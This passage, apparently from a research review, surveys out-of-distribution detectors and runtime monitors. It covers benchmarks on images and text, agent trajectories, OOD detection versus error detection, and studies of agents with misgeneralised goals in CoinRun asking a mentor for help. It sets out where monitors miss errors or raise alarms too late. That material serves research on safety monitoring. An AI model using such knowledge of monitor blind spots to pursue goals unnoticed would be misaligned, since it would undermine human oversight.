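Every method does worse on close inputs. This is partly true by definition, because, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes, the benchmark's designers sorted the ImageNet test sets by how hard they were to detect rather than strictly by similarity of meaning. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the split follows similarity. With a ResNet-18 network, the nearest-neighbour method had an AUROC of 0.93 for distant pictures and 0.91 for close ones.

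The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. The Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the five on ResNet-50 but the best on ViT-B/16, where energy also loses its advantage over softmax. On distant inputs, a method called ASH, which alters the network's internal activity before calculating the energy, scores 0.96 with ResNet-50 but only 0.52 with ViT-B/16, barely better than guessing. A developer therefore cannot safely choose a detector based on its results on another network.

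Stronger networks have made the older tests much easier. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers they compared. The best detector for each test set missed 1.2% of photographs of unfamiliar plants, 21% of textures, and 17% of NINCO, a carefully checked set of difficult images. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best detector after seeing the results, which a developer cannot do for future inputs.

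Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder test from mislabelled images in ImageNet's validation set. These images show things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a small freshwater fish labelled "electric ray". Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 whose true subject they could name. The images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. With EVA02-L, the best detector missed 65% of them. The lowest miss rate for any of the eight classifiers was 64.4%, with a network of 6.7 billion parameters.

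Vision-language models detected more unfamiliar images when their negative labels better matched the objects shown. When Rozumnyi and colleagues took negative labels from a dictionary, the models missed 75% of the unfamiliar images on average. Using a language model to generate 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, such as similar breeds or instruments, reduced the average to 59%, with a best single result of 51%. When the negative labels were the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 14%. The models could therefore recognise most of the objects, and the main obstacle was knowing in advance which ones to list.

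The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) also selects words for a vision-language model, and it again did better on distant inputs than on close ones. It had an AUROC of 0.97 on textures and missed 18% of them. On NINCO, the AUROC was 0.84 and it missed 61%.

A low score on close inputs can also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposedly unfamiliar class was office memos, which the network had seen in training, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the network without the memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A check for this error across 24 standard benchmark pairs flagged one, which was simply a hard pair, so the error doesn't explain the results above.

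### Current results on text

Hofmann and colleagues tested detectors on a language model that summarises BBC news articles. News from other publishers is close to its training data, while Reddit posts and casual chats are more distant. They measured perplexity and entropy on the summaries the model wrote, and applied the other methods to the features it computed from the input text. These are the AUROCs:

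| Method | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AP-OOD | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most methods easily detect Reddit posts and chats as unfamiliar but have trouble with news from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity did worse than guessing on these news articles because the model was often more certain of its summaries of them than of its summaries of familiar text. At the usual threshold, Deep SVDD missed 74% of the articles, while AP-OOD, Hofmann and colleagues' own method, missed 13%.

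AP-OOD improves on the older distance methods by changing how it combines token features. A language model computes a list of features for each token, and the usual approach is to average these lists into one for the whole text. Hofmann and colleagues show how averaging can hide an anomaly. For example, if every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1), both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. AP-OOD preserves the difference by learning which tokens to weight more heavily.

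The improvement was much smaller in translation from English to French. Averaged over eight kinds of unfamiliar text, AP-OOD's best AUROC was 0.77, and it missed 70% of the unfamiliar text at the usual threshold. Perplexity reached 0.72, about as good as the older distance methods. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how many good outputs each task allows. A sentence has relatively few correct translations, so an uncertain translation suggests an unfamiliar sentence, whereas an article has many good summaries. They add that good results on particular test sets may not generalise to other unfamiliar text, because most possible inputs remain untested.

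### What changes for agents

These methods generally treat inputs as independent draws from one fixed distribution. The survey by Yang and colleagues likewise concentrates on single anomalous inputs and leaves out contextual anomalies, which are unusual only because of what came before. An agent's inputs form a sequence, and its own actions influence what it sees next. If s_t is the state of the environment at step t and a_t is the agent's action, the probability of a whole trajectory τ is

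p(τ) = p(s₀) × Π π(a_t | s_t) P(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

Any of the three factors can change. A cleaning robot may start in a new building, which changes p(s₀). An update to its policy π may send it under desks where it never used to go, so it meets unfamiliar scenes in the same building. Or someone may wax the floor, making its wheels slip, which changes P, the way the environment responds to its actions.

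A detector that scores single camera images could flag the new building or the space under the desks. It might miss the slipping wheels, because each image on its own looks normal. To detect slipping, developers can train a model P̂ to predict the next state from the current state and action, and use −log P̂(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t) as the score. The score would be high when the robot drives its wheels forward but the view barely changes. This works like perplexity, except that the prediction also depends on the agent's action.

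Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that detection for autonomous systems has to cover the interaction between agents and the dynamics of the environment as well as the distribution of data. They also distinguish the conditions a system was designed for from those it learned to handle. For a self-driving car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the design, while a rare European sign lies inside it, but the car may have seen too few examples to learn it. Both signs are unfamiliar to the network, but only the Chinese one shows that the car is outside the region it was designed for.

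An agent's mistakes can also make its later inputs less familiar. A robot that takes one wrong turn may reach a room it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Changing the policy can make inputs less familiar too, so a detector threshold based on the old policy's experience may no longer give the intended false positive rate.

False alarms accumulate too. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 200 familiar steps is above 99.99%. To keep that chance at 5%, the detector could flag only about 0.026% of familiar inputs. In the idealised example with normal distributions, this would cut the recall for a single distant input from 64% to 7%, although an agent that stayed in unfamiliar surroundings would give the detector more chances to flag one.

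Successive steps are usually similar, so false alarms tend to cluster and the true figure is less extreme. Developers can allow for this by recording the highest score in each of many familiar episodes and choosing a threshold that 95% of these episodes never exceed. The alarm can still go off at any step, but developers need many complete episodes instead of single inputs, and they have to collect new ones whenever the policy changes substantially.

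## Does detecting an unfamiliar input amount to detecting an error?

The tests in the previous section measured how well detectors separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but people who rely on an AI system usually want to know whether its output is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs differ too much for one to be used to detect the other. Li and colleagues argue that detectors attached to a classifier do not even measure unfamiliarity.

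### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x, and Ω(x) is the correct answer, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, whether or not it is familiar. Retraining the network can change its scope even if the training data stay the same, whereas being OOD depends only on the training distribution. An input can therefore fall into any of four cases, and a perfect OOD detector handles only two of them well:

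| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat". No alarm, and none needed. | An ordinary photograph of a ship, labelled "plane". No alarm, so the error gets through. |
| Unfamiliar input | An overexposed photograph of a truck, labelled "truck". A needless alarm. | A frog shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. A justified alarm. |

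Guérin and colleagues also point out that it is often unclear whether an image is OOD. They brightened test pictures from CIFAR-10 in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The definition of OOD does not determine at which step the pictures became OOD. Even unaltered test pictures almost never lie between training pictures in the mathematical sense, so only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. New classes are easier to define, but a badly corrupted picture of a dog may no longer count as a dog.

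One way to remove the ambiguity is to call a set of images OOD if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But this definition depends on the network, and it applies to whole sets, so a system can't use it to decide what to do with a single image.

### What a perfect detector would miss

To find out how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector. They paired each of three collections of familiar images with nine unfamiliar sets, making 27 pairs. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained altered images, such as blurred ones, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could give the simulated detector the right answer every time. They then counted how many of two networks' errors the detector would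 have caught.

For new classes, the detector's median recall of errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in most of these tests. Recall was even lower for altured images and attacks. Every alarm for new classes was justified, because the network had no correct label to choose, but many alarms for the other sets were needless.

These figures depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier is right on 93% of familiar pictures and receives 10,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 from new classes. It makes 700 errors on the familiar pictures and 10,000 on the others, so a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of all errors. If only 100 pictures come from new classes, the same detector catches 100 errors out of 800, or 12.5%. A system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs therefore gets little protection from even a perfect detector.

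Real detectors also rank differently at finding unfamiliar inputs than at finding errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, and the one with clearly the highest recall for errors did not stand out at finding unfamiliar images. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that scores designed for OOD detection can also be used to predict errors, but *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) says recent studies show that methods optimised for OOD detection are generally not the best at predicting them.

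### Features that hide what is new

Li and colleagues object that a classifier is trained only to tell its known classes apart, so training does not push it to learn features that would distinguish those classes from anything else. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. The features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537.

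Li and colleagues estimated how often a network's features fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Using the features of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both kinds of input. A real detector would not have these labelled examples. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate the more difficult unfamiliar sets from the familiar inputs. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as one that no method based on those features could remove. This is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the inputs.

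A detector can also fail when the useful information is present, because variation in irrelevant features obscures it. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on familiar inputs, and that unfamiliar inputs differ only by having a mean of 3 on one feature. The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100 for familiar inputs and 109 for unfamiliar ones, but its standard deviation within each group is about 14 or 15, so the AUROC is only about 0.67. A detector that used only the relevant feature would reach 0.97, but there is no way to identify that feature from familiar data alone.

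Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. When they used the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. Balachandran found a similar gap using a different signal, the change in a network's internal representation when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 test settings, a classifier trained on inputs labelled as familiar or unfamiliar used this signal to detect unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched it.

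### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Output-based scores can flag a familiar input as unfamiliar when its label is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that these scores distinguished unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones that had several reasonable labels with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Detectors also often miss unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, scores based on the networks' outputs missed over 60% of such inputs on average at the usual threshold. The scores did about as well as guessing on pictures of striped textures, because the networks' confidence was as high for stripes as for familiar objects.

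In one test, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Scores based on the model's outputs failed to flag more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as unfamiliar. SNLI has the same kind of task and the same possible answers, so the model may have answered some of the unflagged examples correctly.

Using an ensemble does not remove the confusion. Disagreement among its members reflects how uncertain the right classifier remains given the training data. More familiar data reduces this uncertainty, so the members can come to agree on unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They kept a network's features fixed and calculated an approximate range of plausible settings for its final layer. With more training data, the range narrowed and the detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse,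 approaching the performance of a single classifier.

This argument depends on enough familiar data singling out one classifier. In a large network, many different parameter settings may fit that data equally well, and ensemble members with different settings could still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. More data therefore need not make every ensemble worse at detecting such inputs, but disagreement remains an indirect measure of unfamiliarity.

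Li and colleagues also tested how much the choice of training outliers matters. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third category, "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third category but often misclassified hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In another experiment, outlier exposure lowered a network's accuracy on altered but recognisable images by more than 10%, by training the network to be unsure about images it could otherwise have classified correctly.

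A perfect model of the familiar data does not guarantee the best detector, because the best detector depends on unfamiliar inputs that the developers have not seen. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, familiar inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. A detector that uses the true density of familiar inputs flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only large numbers gives 0.92. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, flagging only large numbers would give 0.08, while using the density would still give 0.86.

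### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether any method could overcome this problem. They consider collections of possible situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable over a collection if a single algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector in every situation once it has enough data. They prove results for three kinds of collection:

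- **All possible situations.** Detection is not learnable, because the two distributions may overlap.
- **Situations without overlap.** Detection is still not learnable if the available detectors have limited complexity, can flag any given input, and can accept an unlimited number of inputs as familiar. For fully connected neural networks, it is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
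- **Situations with a finite number of familiar distributions.** If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a detector that is nearly the best at accepting familiar inputs and also nearly the best at flagging every unfamiliar distribution paired with it.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, whether an input is more likely to be familiar or unfamiliar depends partly on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a certain kind of picture makes up 2% of familiar inputs and 4% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, such a picture is more likely to be familiar, because familiar pictures of this kind make up 1.8% of all inputs (0.9 × 2%) and unfamiliar ones make up 0.4% (0.1 × 4%). If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, it is more likely to be unfamiliar, because those shares become 1% and 2%. Familiar training data alone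 are not enough to estimate either the 4% or the share of inputs that are unfamiliar.

Digital images meet the condition that the number of inputs is finite, but this offers little practical reassurance because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 256³⁰⁷² possible versions. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, and that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they prove similar limits for the AUROC, so choosing a better threshold would not remove them.

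Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of data needed may vary without limit between situations. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap could be a familiar kind that the sample missed. But if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from all familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the data fill the gaps. Detection is also learnable without such a distance if there is no overlap and one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density.

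These conditions may explain why detectors do well on distant inputs, but developers usually can't check whether they hold for future inputs. The theorems are also only about detecting unfamiliar inputs, so they do not show when a system can detect its own errors.

### Larger models and direct tests of errors

One reply to Li and colleagues is that networks trained on more varied data learn more features, including some not needed for the original classes. Li and colleagues agree that this helps. They compared twelve models of different sizes, and detection generally improved with scale. However, even with the largest model, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on a difficult set of unfamiliar images, and the best real detector did worse than the oracle.

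Guérin and colleagues recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch. Developers can do this whenever they have labelled data, and most existing detectors work without modification. Developers can also improve a detector by fitting it only to the training examples that the network gets right. For a method that draws boxes around familiar features, this raised average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77 without noticeably increasing the share of needless alarms.

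Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested the approach on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended operating conditions. An OOD monitor checked four simple properties of each image, such as brightness. An out-of-model-scope monitor looked for unusual activity inside the network. The network made errors on about 20% of the 2,212 test images, and these were the results:

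| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The out-of-distribution monitor was barely more likely to reject an error than a correct output. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught about as many errors with less than half as many false alarms, but it missed four in five errors. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for use in safety-critical systems.

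On images corrupted with moderate defocus blur, the OOD monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image, including the 58% that the network had handled correctly. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught 22% of the errors and rejected 20% of the correct outputs, so it was hardly better than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues suggest that the corruption affects this monitor as well as the network, and they recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first.

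Judging monitors by errors also requires setting a threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 monitors against nine kinds of threat, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when developers tuned them on examples of the same threat used in the test. Adding examples of the other eight threats did not work as well, and when the threat was unknown, it was better to tune on familiar data alone. Published results that assume a well-chosen threshold may therefore overstate how well a monitor handles unforeseen threats.

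### Checking what the model relies on

A newer approach is to check whether the features behind a model's answer are present in the input. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, applied it to a network that locates the corners of a runway. They split the network's internal activity into 512 recurring patterns. Their images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. They classed patterns about equally common in all four as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style, such as colour. By their measure, about 82% of the network's reliance was on content patterns.

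They then trained a simple classifier to decide from the patterns present whether to trust the network's output. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, it distinguished images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96. Valentin and colleagues also call this out-of-model-scope detection, but they use the term to mean that the necessary features are missing, not that the output is wrong. The images without a runway were crops of the same photographs with all the runway's corners cut off. The test was fairly easy, and the classifier had learned from similar crops. The result does not show whether the method would catch a misplaced corner on a visible runway.

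### Unfamiliar situations and wrong goals

A perfect OOD detector would do better on errors caused by a wrong goal than it did in Guérin and colleagues' experiment. Under Friedl and colleagues' strict definition, an agent with a misgeneralised goal behaves optimally in all training conditions, so its goal errors occur only in unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would flag all of these errors, but it would also flag the same situations for an agent that had learned the right goal. When the coin in CoinRun is moved, an agent that seeks coins and one that runs to the right face the same screen, so a score computed from the screen alone can't be used to predict which of them will fail.

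Real detectors might not flag this input, because the walls, enemies and coin are all familiar and only their arrangement is new. An agent that learned to run right had little reason to learn features for the coin's position, just as the classifier trained on cats had no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog. The agent may also be confident, because running right worked throughout training. The members of an ensemble might not disagree either, since Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved the same way when trained with different random seeds. But the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese internally, so a detector that monitored the right activations could have used that information.

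Judging a monitor by whether it detects errors is harder for agents than for classifiers. Running to the right is a good move until the agent passes the coin, so a single action may not reveal the error. Developers also have no examples of the error from training. Checking which features an agent relies on could even give false reassurance. The end wall is present in every level, so a test like Valentin and colleagues', which looks for features that are equally common everywhere, might class it as content.

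What counts as "out-of-distribution" is also ambiguous. Every CoinRun level has a new layout, so a detector that flagged any new layout would flag every level. To flag only the levels where the agent might pursue the wrong goal, designers would have to know that the coin's position matters, and if they knew that, they could have varied it during training.

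## Do detectors notice when a game-playing agent is about to pursue the wrong goal?

An agent trained in CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level runs past a coin that is placed anywhere else. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a detector could prompt such an agent to ask for help in time from a mentor, a person or system that can show it the right action or take over.

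### Asking for help in CoinRun

The experiment had four steps:

1. Trinh and colleagues trained a "weak" agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end.
2. They trained an "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. It stood in for a human mentor.
3. They ran the weak agent on ordinary levels again, recorded a detector's score at every time step, and used percentiles of these scores as thresholds.
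4. They ran the weak agent on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the score passed the threshold, the expert chose the action for that one step, and the weak agent then carried on.

The researchers compared detectors that asked for help equally often, rather than assigning a value to the expert's time, because that value would differ so much between applications.

The first five signals came from the weak agent's output, which gives a probability to each possible action. Depending on the signal, the agent asked for help when the entropy was high or when one of four values was low: the highest probability, the highest logit, or the probability or logit of the action it had picked. All five signals led to a higher average score than the agent got without help, even when it asked very rarely. None was significantly better than the others.

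However, the agent asked for help no more often in the new levels than in the old ones. With a threshold that 20% of training steps would have crossed, it asked for help at close to 20% of steps in the new levels, and the rates also matched at other percentages. If every step in the new levels counts as unfamiliar, recall was about equal to the false positive rate at every threshold, which means an AUROC of about 0.5. This measure is harsh because many of those steps look ordinary, but it shows that the agent was no less certain overall in the new levels.

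The agent also tended to ask for help too late to prevent the mistake. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. In training, the level had always ended at the wall with a reward, so standing there while the game continued was unfamiliar.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the centre of the familiar data. They fitted one version to the game's images and another to the weak agent's internal features, taken from the last layer before its output. The feature version did clearly better than the output-based signals, but the image version did only slightly better.

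Neither beat the much simpler rule of asking for help with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking did significantly better than the output-based signals and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because it spreads requests over the whole level, so the expert can steer the agent before it passes the coin. Deep SVDD on features also triggered requests throughout the level, but the researchers found no link between those requests and the appearance of the coin, so its higher scores aren't evidence that it detected anything relevant.

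### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how well help-seeking could work, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate network on the test levels themselves. At each step, the network decided only whether to use the weak agent's action or the expert's. Developers normally can't train on the situations an agent will face in the future, but this test can still reveal whether the available information is enough to decide when to ask for help.

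One version of the network received the game's image, and the other received the weak agent's internal features. Both scored far higher than random asking and every detector, and higher than the expert playing alone. But they learned to ask for help in different situations. The image-based network asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The feature-based network asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% of the time when it was absent.

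The feature-based network mostly asked for the expert's help near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so asking there helped the agent collect coins even though the network did not detect them. Judging a monitor by the agent's score alone can therefore be misleading. This network greatly improved the score but did not respond to the one thing that separated the intended goal from the proxy.

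Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers trained the network to raise the score, not to find coins. The features might still contain some trace of the coin that is harder to use than the ledges, or that trace might exist only in earlier layers. Training a classifier to tell from each layer whether a coin is in view would be a more direct test.

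If the conclusion is right, it limits monitors that read internal states. Such a monitor can use only the information that the agent's network has kept, whatever score or threshold it applies. In goal misgeneralisation, the network is most likely to have discarded information about the object that would reveal the wrong goal, because that object was redundant in training.

A monitor that reads the raw image does have the coin in its input, but the coin takes up very few pixels, while the backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary from level to level. A score that treats all this variation alike can easily miss that the coin has moved. The image-based network could pick out the coin only because it had learned from test levels that the coin mattered.

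The limit does not apply equally to every agent. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied did track the cheese, perhaps because the cheese had moved around during training. Before relying on such a monitor, developers can check whether an agent represents a particular object, but they have to know which object to check.

### When the expert keeps control

In a follow-up study by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), the expert kept control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Plaut, a co-author of both studies, considers this more suitable for high-stakes uses, where the expert should take over whenever uncertainty is substantial. Plaut's research agenda lists the paper as under submission and summarises its results in a graph.

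Two simple methods performed best in CoinRun: MaxProb, which requested help when the agent's highest action probability fell below a threshold, and "Heuristic", which requested help with a fixed probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did not beat a baseline that randomly chose, at the start of each level, whether to give the whole level to the expert.

The names are confusing, because the earlier study's random baseline also asked with a fixed probability at every step. It therefore corresponds to Heuristic in the follow-up, not to the new random baseline. The new baseline is easier to beat because it ignores everything that happens during a level. If it hands over a share p of the levels, its average score is simply

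(1 − p) × (score without help) + p × (expert's score)

MaxProb did worse than asking for help at random steps in the first study but was among the best methods in the second. Much of this is probably because the expert gave only one action per request in the first study but kept control in the second. When the agent asks for help at the far wall and gets a single action, it takes one step back and then runs right again. An expert who keeps control can walk all the way back to the coin, so a late alarm is good enough.

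Heuristic benefits in a similar way. After t steps, the chance that the agent has asked for help is 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. If q is 0.5%, it is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. Levels where the agent happens to hit the coin on its way right usually end before it asks. If it gets stuck at the wall, the game goes on until it does ask. The agent therefore gets help in the levels where it needs it, even though the rule uses no information about what is on the screen.

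As Plaut points out, this works only because going to the wall instead of the coin is harmless in CoinRun. If touching the wall killed the agent, and it usually got there after 60 steps, then with the same q the expert would have taken over in only 26% of levels by that point. MaxProb would probably lose its advantage too if its alarms still came mainly at the wall. Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

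The differences between the methods were also fairly small. The vertical axis of Plaut's graph runs from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even an agent that never asked for help did quite well, presumably because many coins lay in its path. Plaut calls all the methods moderately successful at best, and suggests that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than OOD detection research usually covers.

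*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of tasks, comparing 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including video games, grid mazes and simulated robot tasks. Here the agent could also take control back. For each request, the researchers deducted a fraction α of the expert's average reward per action, and they averaged the results over several values of α.

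The agents could not practise with the expert before the test, so the researchers needed another way to choose a rule for when to ask the expert for help. They trained a weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks and had the fully trained agent act as its expert. A rule that worked well for this pair should also work for the fully trained agent and the real expert. This method was effective in several environments, but it requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new tasks.

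No rule for deciding when to ask for help was consistently the best, and all of them fell well short of a near-optimal rule trained on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the simplicity of the rules they considered, not to how they chose among them. In many of their tasks the agent may have lacked the skill to succeed, so the weakness of current methods is not limited to cases where an agent pursues the wrong goal.

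### Alarms that come too late

CoinRun has no serious accidents, so it can't show whether an alarm would prevent one. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Can you trust your Agent?* with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes under its training conditions. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

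The study compared three detectors. A nearest-neighbour method measured how far each state was from familiar ones, a second predicted several future states from the recent sequence, and a third predicted the next state from the current state and action. All three did well by the usual measure, with an average AUROC between 0.89 and 0.90 for telling steps in the changed tasks from ordinary ones.

Haider and colleagues then worked out when an alarm would have had to come. They replayed each dangerous episode and stopped the arm one step before the fall, then two steps before, and so on until stopping prevented it. The arm had to stop between 10 and 20 steps before the fall on average, depending on the change. The researchers set the detectors' thresholds to let 99% of ordinary steps pass, and counted an alarm as a success only if it came early enough. These are the results for the detector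 that predicted the next state:

| Change | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by stopping | AUROC | Flagged in time | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as long, wide and high | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
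| Box sliding sideways | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

Across the five changes, this detector flagged an average of 65% of dangerous episodes in time, and the other two flagged 52% and 55%. All three also flagged most harmless episodes, with average false positive rates between 81% and 85%.

The large box shows that a detector with a nearly perfect AUROC can be of little use. The detector raised an alarm in almost every episode, whether or not the arm was about to drop the box. It correctly detected that the box was unfamiliar, but this did not help predict a fall. Stopping the arm at every alarm would have prevented nearly all the accidents, but it would also have interrupted nearly all the successful episodes.

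With the heavy box, the alarms often came too late. The detectors received only measurements of position and movement, which could not show the extra weight until the arm began to handle the box. The nearest-neighbour method flagged just 10% of these dangerous episodes in time, because the individual positions looked normal. It did better than the other methods when the box started near the edge of the table, where the position itself was unusual.

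With the sliding box, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents because the box kept moving anyway, so even a perfect detector could have scored no more than 40%. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is overly sensitive but not very specific, and that its value depends on whether the fallback policy is safe.

### Changes that stay hard to detect

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested which kinds of change a detector can find. They used LunarLander, a simple game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses one of four engine actions. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then introduced nine kinds of fault, each in 20 flights. Each fault began at step 166 of a possible 500.

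A detector can appear to find a fault because its scores rise as a flight goes on. One method, which measured how quickly similar flights drift apart, separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.81 even in flights with no fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after the fault with the same step of a normal flight. The method's average AUROC then fell from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

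The table shows the best detector's result for each fault and the average number of steps before it raised an alarm. If a detector never raised an alarm, the delay counted as 334 steps.

| Fault | Best AUROC | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensor readings | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings dropping to zero | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | 0.997 | 0.0 |
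| An engine action that sticks | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements larger than normal | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements that gradually become larger | 0.869 | 326 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 | 323 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |

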